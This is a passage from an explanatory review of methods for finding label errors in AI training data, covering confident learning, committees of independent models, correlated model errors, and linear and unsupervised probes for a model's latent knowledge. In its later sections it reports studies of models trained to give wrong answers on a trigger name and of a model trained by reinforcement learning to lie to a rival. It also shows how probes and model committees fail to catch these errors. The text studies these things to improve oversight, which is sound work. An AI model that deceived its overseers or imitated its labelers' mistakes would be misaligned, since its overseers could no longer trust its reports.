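The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, produced the lowest estimate and the lowest recall, although its flags were the most precise. Recall tended to be higher in categories where errors were rarer. It was 36% for specifications, where 3.4% of labels were wrong, and 12% for letters, where 30.7% were wrong.

Flagging every page where the model's prediction differs from the label found more errors, with a recall of 23.5% to 38.4% and only slightly lower precision. The thresholds that helped with uneven classes therefore seem to have lowered recall here. Larson and Leach also used cleanlab's score for how well each label fits the model's probabilities. Among the 4,719 pages with the lowest scores, 34.5% to 40.0% had wrong or unsure labels, about three times the share in a random selection. Checking only these pages would save reviewers a lot of time, but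 they would still miss most of the errors.

### Pages with no right category and criteria written later

Confident learning assumes that every item belongs to one of the listed classes. Of 4,719 pages from the test split, 2,511 fitted no category, 640 fitted several, and 402 remained uncertain. Only 1,166 had a single correct category that the original labelers had missed.

These 1,166 pages are 2.9% of the test split, which is within the range that confident learning estimated. The total is close only because false alarms offset missed errors. The method flagged only 11.1% to 26.1% of the 1,166, hardly more than the 10.3% to 22.3% it flagged of the rest. Pages without a correct category therefore explain much of the gap between the estimate and 11.8%, but very little of the low recall.

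The definitions are a more serious difficulty. Larson and Leach wrote them after the fact, and they say another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially the one between letters and memos. If we accept the original label in every dispute between letter and memo or between invoice and budget, the error rate for the whole dataset falls from 10.5% to about 8.8%, so these two boundaries don't account for most of the errors. The pages that fit no category are harder to judge, because they make up about half of all the errors and broader definitions would put some of them in a category.

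Recall also depends on the definitions. If a memo on headed paper can count as a letter, a detector that leaves it unflagged has made no mistake. But the definitions mostly describe what each category already contained, which should have favored a detector that learned from those same labels. The review probably missed some errors, since the project lead rechecked only a sample of the "yes" answers. If so, some of the flags counted as false alarms were correct, and confident learning's precision was higher than the table shows.

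### What the detector had learned

The clearest failure involves pages whose only text is a notice such as "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". RVL-CDIP contains 494 of these pages, and 375 are wrongly labeled "advertisement". The test split has 54 of them. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one, including the 11 that had a different label. On the 43 pages labeled "advertisement", the prediction matches the label, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. On the other 11, a detector might flag a conflict, but it would propose "advertisement" as the correction.

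The same thing happened with ordinary mistakes. For the 1,166 test pages with a corrected category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the original wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time. Most of these mistakes were therefore predictable, at least for this model.

About one in eight of the dataset's memos is mislabeled "letter", and it isn't obvious how the models could predict which ones. If these errors were scattered at random, the best prediction for every memo would be "memo", and confident learning would easily find the mislabeled ones. Something on the page must have helped the models tell which memos the library had filed as letters.

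The identification codes that lawyers had stamped on the documents are probably part of the answer. They appear on 92% of the pages and show where a page sat in the archive. A classifier that used only the codes matched 69% of the labels. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from test pages that had no single clear category, image models matched the original labels 11.6 to 18.3 percentage points less often. On the other pages, the drop was only 2.2 to 3.6 points. A model can therefore use a code as it would a labeler's name, to imitate the habits of whoever labeled the page.

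Duplicates probably helped as well. Almost half of the 1,166 pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, such as another copy of the same form. If the library had misfiled both, the model had in effect already been trained on the wrong answer. The predictions were less independent of the suspect labels than "out-of-sample" implies, so the test may be somewhat unfair to confident learning.

The models could have learned better categories. LayoutLMv3 had learned the library's mistakes from the original labels, and when Larson and Leach retrained it on corrected labels, its accuracy on the corrected test split rose from 94.6% to 97.5%. That is a gain of roughly 1,000 pages, and only 1,166 pages had changed category, so the retrained model probably got most of them right.

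Larson and Leach caution that one dataset can't establish how confident learning behaves in general, but there is a general reason to expect this failure. A perfect predictor of labels would favor the most likely label for each input, and a predictable error is, by definition, a wrong label that is also the most likely one. The prediction therefore matches the label, and the detector finds no conflict. The thresholds allow exceptions for close calls, like page 5 in the example, but not when the model is confident. Real models are imperfect, so they will catch some predictable errors they have failed to learn, but they should catch fewer as they improve.

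Such a detector can find only labels that break the pattern. These are mostly slips, along with occasional mistakes on items that labelers usually get right. Neither kind of error rewards a model for simulating the labeler.

In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, 40 were errors that the model could both detect and predict, 30 were slips, and 30 were errors that the model shared. A detector that had learned the labels perfectly would flag the 30 slips and miss the other 70 errors. If the developers removed the slips, the error rate would fall from 10% to 7.2%. The honest reporter would then match 930 of the remaining 970 labels and the labeler simulator would match all 970, so the simulator would still lead by 40 labels. To reduce that lead, the developers would need a detector that uses information from outside these labels.

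## Disagreement between independent models

The outside information can come from a model that was not trained on the labels. Developers give it each item without the label, compare its answer with the label, and send the conflicts to reviewers. In the tobacco archive, a general-purpose model would probably not have classified a page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" as an advertisement, because it could not have learned the library's habit of labeling such pages that way.

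"Disagreement probing" has no settled meaning, but the name fits several versions of this procedure. Developers can use one outside model, poll a committee of them, or compare an outside model with one trained on the labels. None of these involves a probe that reads internal activations. Each version works only to the extent that the outside models are independent of the labelers. An outside model does not help if it learned from the same labels or makes the same mistakes for some other reason.

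### Two predictors

An outside model's disagreement with a label suggests that an error is detectable, but not that it is predictable. To find the errors that would reward a model for simulating the labeler, developers also need a second model that has learned the labelers' habits from their labels, and they need to use it only on examples it wasn't trained on. If the second model predicts the label that was given, and the outside model confidently predicts a different one, the error is probably both predictable and detectable. This comparison follows from the definitions of those two terms and isn't an established method.

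The earlier example has 1,000 labels, including 40 errors that are detectable and predictable, 30 detectable slips and 30 shared errors. The outside predictor here is the model itself, before any training on these labels. Suppose it confidently rejects 32 of the 40 predictable errors, 24 of the slips, none of the shared errors and 18 of the 900 correct labels. Suppose also that the label predictor reproduces all the predictable and shared errors, none of the slips, and all but 20 of the correct labels.

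| | Outside predictor confidently rejects the label | Outside predictor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Label predictor gives the label** | 48 labels: 32 predictable errors, 16 correct | 902 labels: 864 correct, 30 shared errors, 8 predictable errors |
| **Label predictor gives another answer** | 26 labels: 24 slips, 2 correct | 24 labels: 18 correct, 6 slips |

Reviewers who checked the 48 labels in the top left cell would find 80% of the errors that favor the simulator. The outside predictor alone would flag 74 labels, of which 56 would be errors, including 24 slips. Confident learning looks for labels in the bottom row, which has no predictable errors.

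Removing the 32 errors would reduce the simulator's lead from 40 labels to 8. If reviewers corrected them instead, the honest reporter would match 962 labels, and a simulator that kept repeating the old mistakes would match only 938. But a simulator that learned which mistakes reviewers correct would match 970, so it would still lead by 8 because of the errors left uncorrected. The reviewers also have to know more than the original labelers did, since someone with the same misconception would confirm the wrong label.

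The best outside predictor depends on the purpose. To find out how strongly a dataset would push a particular model toward simulation, developers should use that model as the predictor. If they only want cleaner labels, they can use one or more models that are accurate on the subject.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many labels might land in the top left cell. A second labeler, from a different model family, disagreed with the gold label on 37 of 1,065 test items. A trained model missed the gold label on 39.9% of those 37 items, averaged over four training runs, and on 12.2% of the rest. It therefore matched the disputed gold label on about 22 of the 37. Those gold labels could be predictable errors, or they could be correct and the second labeler wrong. Only someone reviewing the items could determine which.

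### Committees of language models

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four language models, each with four differently worded prompts, to judge whether a short text was consistent with a source. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities and compared the resulting answer with the existing label on 640 items from four datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed the conflicts without seeing either answer. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The label was "inconsistent", the models' average probability for "consistent" was 98%, and the reviewers judged the text consistent.

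The committee disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The reported percentages imply that about 46% of these conflicts were label errors, ranging from 28% in a set of paraphrases to 62% in a set of dialogues. When the committee was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the conflicts were label errors. This precision is useful, but the study can't measure recall because the reviewers accepted every label that the committee agreed with.

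Nahum and colleagues also provide the closest real case to the two-predictor comparison. They tested models that had never trained on these datasets and small models fine-tuned on the original labels, scoring both groups against the original and the corrected labels. After the corrections, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while that of DeBERTa-v3, one of the fine-tuned models, fell from 76% to 73%. Since the corrections changed about 13% of the labels, DeBERTa must have given the original wrong answer on roughly 60% of the changed items. A version of DeBERTa that had first trained on other datasets for a similar task stayed at 87%, so it repeated only about half of the errors.

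GPT-4's gain is partly automatic, because GPT-4 was part of the committee and the reviewers changed labels only where the committee had disagreed with them. DeBERTa's drop is better evidence that a model trained on flawed labels reproduces some of the flaws, but DeBERTa may have learned only a general tendency to answer "inconsistent". Too many of the original labels were "inconsistent". Of the items whose labels changed, 58% were really consistent, and DeBERTa called only 36% of them consistent. The general tendency could explain much of this even if DeBERTa learned nothing detailed about the labelers.

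Developers who can review more questions can set a lower threshold for disagreement. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the official answer. In one, a person has 14 bags of cookies and the solver must say how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2. Across 14 text benchmarks with 3,062 questions, they removed 310 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to only 26. Disagreement therefore led them to bad questions much more often than to wrong answers to clear ones. They call their counts a lower bound because they didn't inspect questions on which every model gave the official answer.

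Precision was much lower in a specialized field. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these by searching authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases. It found that the models' answer was right and the official one wrong in 238 cases (23.8%), and that the official answer was right in 653 (65.4%). Most of the remaining cases were uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

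GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models that had voted, yet it rejected most of the flags once it could look things up. Access to evidence seems to have mattered more than another opinion would have. By contrast, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 98% precision for a model that reviewed 100 grade-school math questions, where leading models rarely make mistakes. On hard questions, unanimous agreement between models isn't enough to show that a label is wrong. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), researchers checked three flagged graduate-level science questions by hand and found independent evidence that the label was wrong for only one.

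### Which models object

Counting votes ignores the fact that some models know more than others. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, stronger models should match it less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test by borrowing a formula from the study of school exams. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the label is

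P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c and d are the probabilities for very weak and very strong models. For each item, they fitted the formula once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, the strongest models are moving away from the label, and the test flags it.

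One study used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Of the 200 labels it ranked most suspicious, 95% were wrong. Ranking labels instead by how many of the 114 models disagreed with them gave 73.5%, while counting only the ten strongest models gave 91.5%, so most of the useful information came from the strong models' answers. But GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, after combining the judgments of several other strong models. A mistake shared by strong models could therefore cause a correct label to be flagged and then judged wrong.

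The study also shows that an outside model may not be independent. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model, matched 78% of the preference labels that the test had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Either way, it would be a poor choice for checking those labels. Developers can catch this problem by testing a model on a small set of known label errors before they rely on it.

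### Mistakes that models share

Agreement among models is strong evidence only if the models make different mistakes, and they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

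Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges take part. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine missed the answer favored by most of 100 people on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. On the 319 items where the nine voted unanimously, they differed from the human majority 29 times. Some of those 29 may be reasonable minority readings, but nine identical votes clearly don't amount to proof. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost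 to correlation.

The newest models may make more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

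Adding weaker models to a committee makes its errors somewhat more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the eleven-model committee, though the most independent, was right 91.5% of the time, while the vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time.

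These measurements can make models' mistakes look more correlated than they are, which is a serious problem for label checking. They count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the benchmark's label, so when the label is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as wrong. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on 6% of yes-or-no questions, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The correlation between their measured errors would be about 0.21. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each model's true error rate were 3%, it would be about 0.59.

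Hossain and colleagues measured the 0.56 correlation on RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks in which Land and Bikel found wrong labels. Some of the apparent correlation may therefore come from label errors that all three models detected. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges, but those judges already disagreed with 37% of the labels, so a few more disagreements made little difference. Label errors could have a large effect on the correlation among models that disagree with only 8%. When models reject the same label, an independent check is needed to tell whether the label or the models are wrong.

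### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA measures how much they agree beyond that:

κ_p = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

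Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has k options, it equals

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

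For example, two models that each assign 80% probability to the right answer on four-option questions have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ_p is about 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). This is probably because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues describe. A model that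 checks labels written by a similar model will miss errors for the same reason.

A strong model also gained less from a weak model's labels when the two models were more similar. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and the gain in accuracy was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. The weak model answered some questions correctly that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model got 42% of these questions right. A labeler with different knowledge can therefore teach a stronger model something new, but not if the stronger model rejects every label it disagrees with.

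Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that κ_p rose with capability. Wrong labels may explain part of the trend, since they make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer. They probably don't explain all of it, because these models were still far from perfect on the two benchmarks. If the trend is real, committees of the best models will become less useful for finding errors that any one of them would miss.

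### Where the wrong labels fall

A different measure asks whether label errors coincide with the model's own. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, define it as

δ = P(label wrong | model wrong) − P(label wrong | model right).

A large positive δ means that labels tend to be wrong where the model is also wrong, so the model is unlikely to detect the errors. A negative δ means that labels tend to be wrong where the model is right.

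The researchers used δ to compare ways an image-interpreting model can train itself without human labels. Several existing methods reward the model for giving its most common answer, or for answers it judges to be good. For these methods, δ ranged from +22 to +79 percentage points. When one method trained the model on questions blind people had asked about their photographs, the model's most common answer was "unanswerable" in 99.2% of training steps, even though many of the questions had answers, so training mostly reinforced the mistake.

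In SIMIT, the model instead invents a similar question, chooses its answer, and then creates an image to match. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 12% of the resulting labels to be wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for the other methods, and δ was −6.5 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because SIMIT's labels belong to the invented questions, while "model wrong" refers to the original ones. But it shows that a model can produce training labels whose errors don't simply repeat its own mistakes.

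The label errors that reward simulating the labeler occur where the model is right, so a low δ isn't always a good sign for honesty, and a high δ doesn't rule these errors out. In the 1,000-label example, the model is wrong only on the 30 shared errors, so the label is wrong in 100% of those cases and in 70 of the other 970, or 7.2%. δ is therefore about +93 points, even though 40 errors favor the simulator. Developers who are worried about simulation should look separately at the second term, the label error rate where the model is right, and then use a label predictor to find out how many of those errors are predictable.

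## Reading a model's own answer from its internal state

Developers can also check the labels against the internal activations of the model trained on them. Even if the model has learned to repeat its labelers' mistakes, its activations may still contain the right answer, and a probe may be able to extract it.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe takes the list from one layer and one token and computes

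p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Developers fit w and b on statements that they know to be true or false, and leave the model itself unchanged. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can record every artificial neuron perfectly. It describes a probe that separated truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

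To check a label, developers give the model the item and its label, and the probe estimates whether the label is correct. Suppose labelers have rejected the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and the model has learned to reject it too. If the probe gives the claim a 90% probability of being true, it exposes an error that neither confident learning nor the model's own answer would reveal.

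A probe is worth using only if it adds information to the model's output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model's answers might be useless. The output scores may rank answers well but have a badly placed cutoff, the activations may contain information about the answer that the output scores lack, or the model may not have computed the answer at all. Only the second case requires a probe. On their logic problems, the smallest model's output scores ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 88.7% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%), and a probe did so 96.4% of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures were 98.0% and 98.9%, so the probe added almost nothing. However, nobody had trained these models on wrong answers to the problems. Such training pushes a model's output away from the answer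 it computes internally, so a probe is more likely to help with a labeler simulator.

A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could predict the first digit of the correct sum even when the model's answer was wrong. The activations also contain the numbers to be added, so the probes could have learned to add them. The probes were accurate only in deeper layers, and the numbers should be available earlier. This is some evidence that the probes weren't adding, but it doesn't rule it out.

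### Probes without labels

Training a probe on flawed labels could teach it the flaws. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method writes each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both versions, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes the average of

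[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 50% for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This worked well on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more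 accurate on the test questions.

The main objection is that other features share this structure with truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero. "The labeler will say yes" is one such feature, so the loss doesn't favor the truth over the labeler's view.

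The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so the researchers also tested what trained probes learn. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. On the questions where those views mattered, almost half of the probes learned them, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

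These prompts were artificial, and one described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. With a model that had additional training in following instructions, Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to get a similarly clear result. But a dataset full of predictable label errors also contains an opinion, that of the labelers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, which should remove a distracting feature if the groups correspond to it.

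### Models trained to make mistakes

Researchers need a model whose mistakes they know to test whether a probe recovers the truth when the model gives wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 32 + 25 = 67 and reject 57.

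The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method was logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, on pairs of opposite answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's labels had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best probe trained on the easy questions reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

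Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. That is discouraging, because the main attraction of a method that needs no labels is that developers can use it on questions nobody can answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had switched to giving wrong answers. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how much the outputs on each new question differed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of untruthful behavior.

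These results may be too optimistic about natural label errors. The name "Bob" marks exactly when the model should give wrong answers, and many of Bob's rules are simple, such as answering according to whether a sentence contains a negation. Natural errors usually come without such a signal. The researchers also trained each model on Alice's correct answers to the same kind of question, which encouraged it to keep representing the truth. A model trained on labels that always reject the claim about vitamin D gets no correct labels for that claim.

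Recovery also depends on the training method. The main experiments changed the models only slightly, by adding small sets of weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% in the harder test. For one model, varying the prompt wording lowered average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It compared the activations of 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes, with those of the original models. The differences revealed the training topic even when the models processed unrelated text. An AI agent that could inspect these differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training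 data removed most of the effect. The results suggest that planted behavior can be unusually easy to find, though the study didn't include the quirky models and looked for the topic of the training rather than the truth of an answer.

Probes seem to help less with natural errors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each factual question and had a probe choose the best one. This raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could help.

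### Labels that support one another

A newer method looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization. It uses a model's output probabilities instead of its activations, but it has the same aim of finding the model's own answers. It scores a set of labels by

U = α · Σ log P(label | item, all the other labeled items) − number of contradictions

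The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. For example, if the labels mark which of several math solutions are correct, a model that understands math can see the pattern and predict the next label. The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", but then two different answers to the same problem would both be marked correct, which counts as a contradiction. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

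The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and sometimes if U falls, but less often as the search goes on. On grade-school math and questions about common misconceptions, the resulting labels worked as well as correct ones. For judging which of two chatbot responses was better, they worked better than labels from crowd workers.

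The most relevant test for label errors asked which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five people labeled some of the pairs. Their labels never contradicted one another, so a consistency check would have found no errors, but only 53.8% of the labels on the training pairs and 60% on the test pairs were right. A model trained on its own coherent labels was right about 80% of the time.

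The model's accuracy is 20 points higher than people's, so if both test figures hold for the same pairs, it must have had the right answer for at least 20 of the 40 pairs in every 100 that people got wrong. When the two disagreed, the human label would have been wrong at least two-thirds of the time. Many of people's errors were therefore detectable, but it isn't clear how many were predictable, because people who are right only slightly more often than chance may mostly be guessing.

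Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference, and it did no better than chance. Its disagreement with labels based on that preference would therefore not be evidence that the labels were wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which coherence methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates whatever produced the data.

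This account also implies that coherent labels need not be true. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the same search to predict how people with different viewpoints would answer survey questions. For the three viewpoints with the least accurate predictions, having a person answer the four questions with the least certain predictions and then running the search again raised accuracy by up to 33%. Coherence is therefore useful for predicting opinions, but a consistent labeler's mistakes could also form a coherent set. In the blog task, the authors' real gender was apparently easier for the model to reconstruct than the labelers' beliefs about it. The truth might not be easier to reconstruct when a misconception is common in the model's training data.

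### When something else stands out

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used less convenient data to test contrast-consistent search, other probes and a variant of the coherence search that needs less compute. They also trained probes on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, to see whether the probes would work on harder questions.

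In the first test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods follow whatever feature is most prominent to the model, and that someone's agreement is more prominent than punctuation.

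They found the same problem without adding anything to the data. For a collection of political statements, the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. Every method except some combinations of probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. If labelers' errors also followed their politics, these methods could reproduce the errors instead of exposing them.

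The second challenge was to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on data in which 99% or all of the commands were safe. Only one method had an AUROC above 0.75, and it had learned from the separate number comparisons instead of the commands. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Checking labels often creates a similar imbalance. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, then "this label is correct" is true 96.7% of the time.

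Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident only about the math, but every method tested was about as confident about the politics. Averaging several probes or combining easy labels with unlabeled data helped in some tests, but not reliably. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers most want these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against.

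Even an ordinary probe trained on labels may learn little that isn't visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to tell whether a model's long solution to a hard math problem had reached the right answer. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used only text features, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probes' advantage was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

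The researchers then trained probes to find where a solution had gone wrong, meaning the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer. They compared the probes with a simple rule that used only the solution's length and chose a step a fixed fraction of the way through. On the smaller model's solutions, the rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time. The probes were that close 46.3% of the time on average and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes beat the rule in one of two setups, so the activations probably contain some information about the location beyond what the length provides.

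The probe also missed some kinds of mistakes far more often than others. When the larger model gave a wrong answer but could still have reached the right one by continuing differently, the probe rated the wrong answer as probably correct 47% of the time. On problems the model seemed unable to solve from the start, it did so 80% of the time. If a labeler had accepted these wrong answers too, most of them would be errors shared by the labeler and the model, and a probe can't extract a better answer than the model has.

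The researchers in this study trained their probes on stored labels, some of which were wrong. For example, "true" was marked incorrect when the answer key said "yes". Correcting the labels raised the detection AUROC by at most 0.004, so the errors hardly affected the result. But they were predictable from the form of the answer, so a probe could learn to reproduce them.

### The truth or the labeler's view

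Training on flawed labels rewards a probe, like a model, for matching the labels, including their errors. If a linear probe can extract both the model's own best guess and its prediction of what the labeler will say, training favors the prediction of the labeler. Keeping only labels that are certainly right would remove this advantage, but a probe for the model's best guess and a probe for the labeler's answer would then fit the data equally well.

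*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail when the truth and the rewarded answer always match in its training data. The prompt told a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning trained the model to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The truth was always the rewarded answer in conversations with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. On conversations with a rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006, which means it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards.

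The model still seemed to represent the truth, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. This probe had a slight advantage over the first because it had about twice as many examples. The secret number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of it, which is easier than finding a conclusion the model reached by itself.

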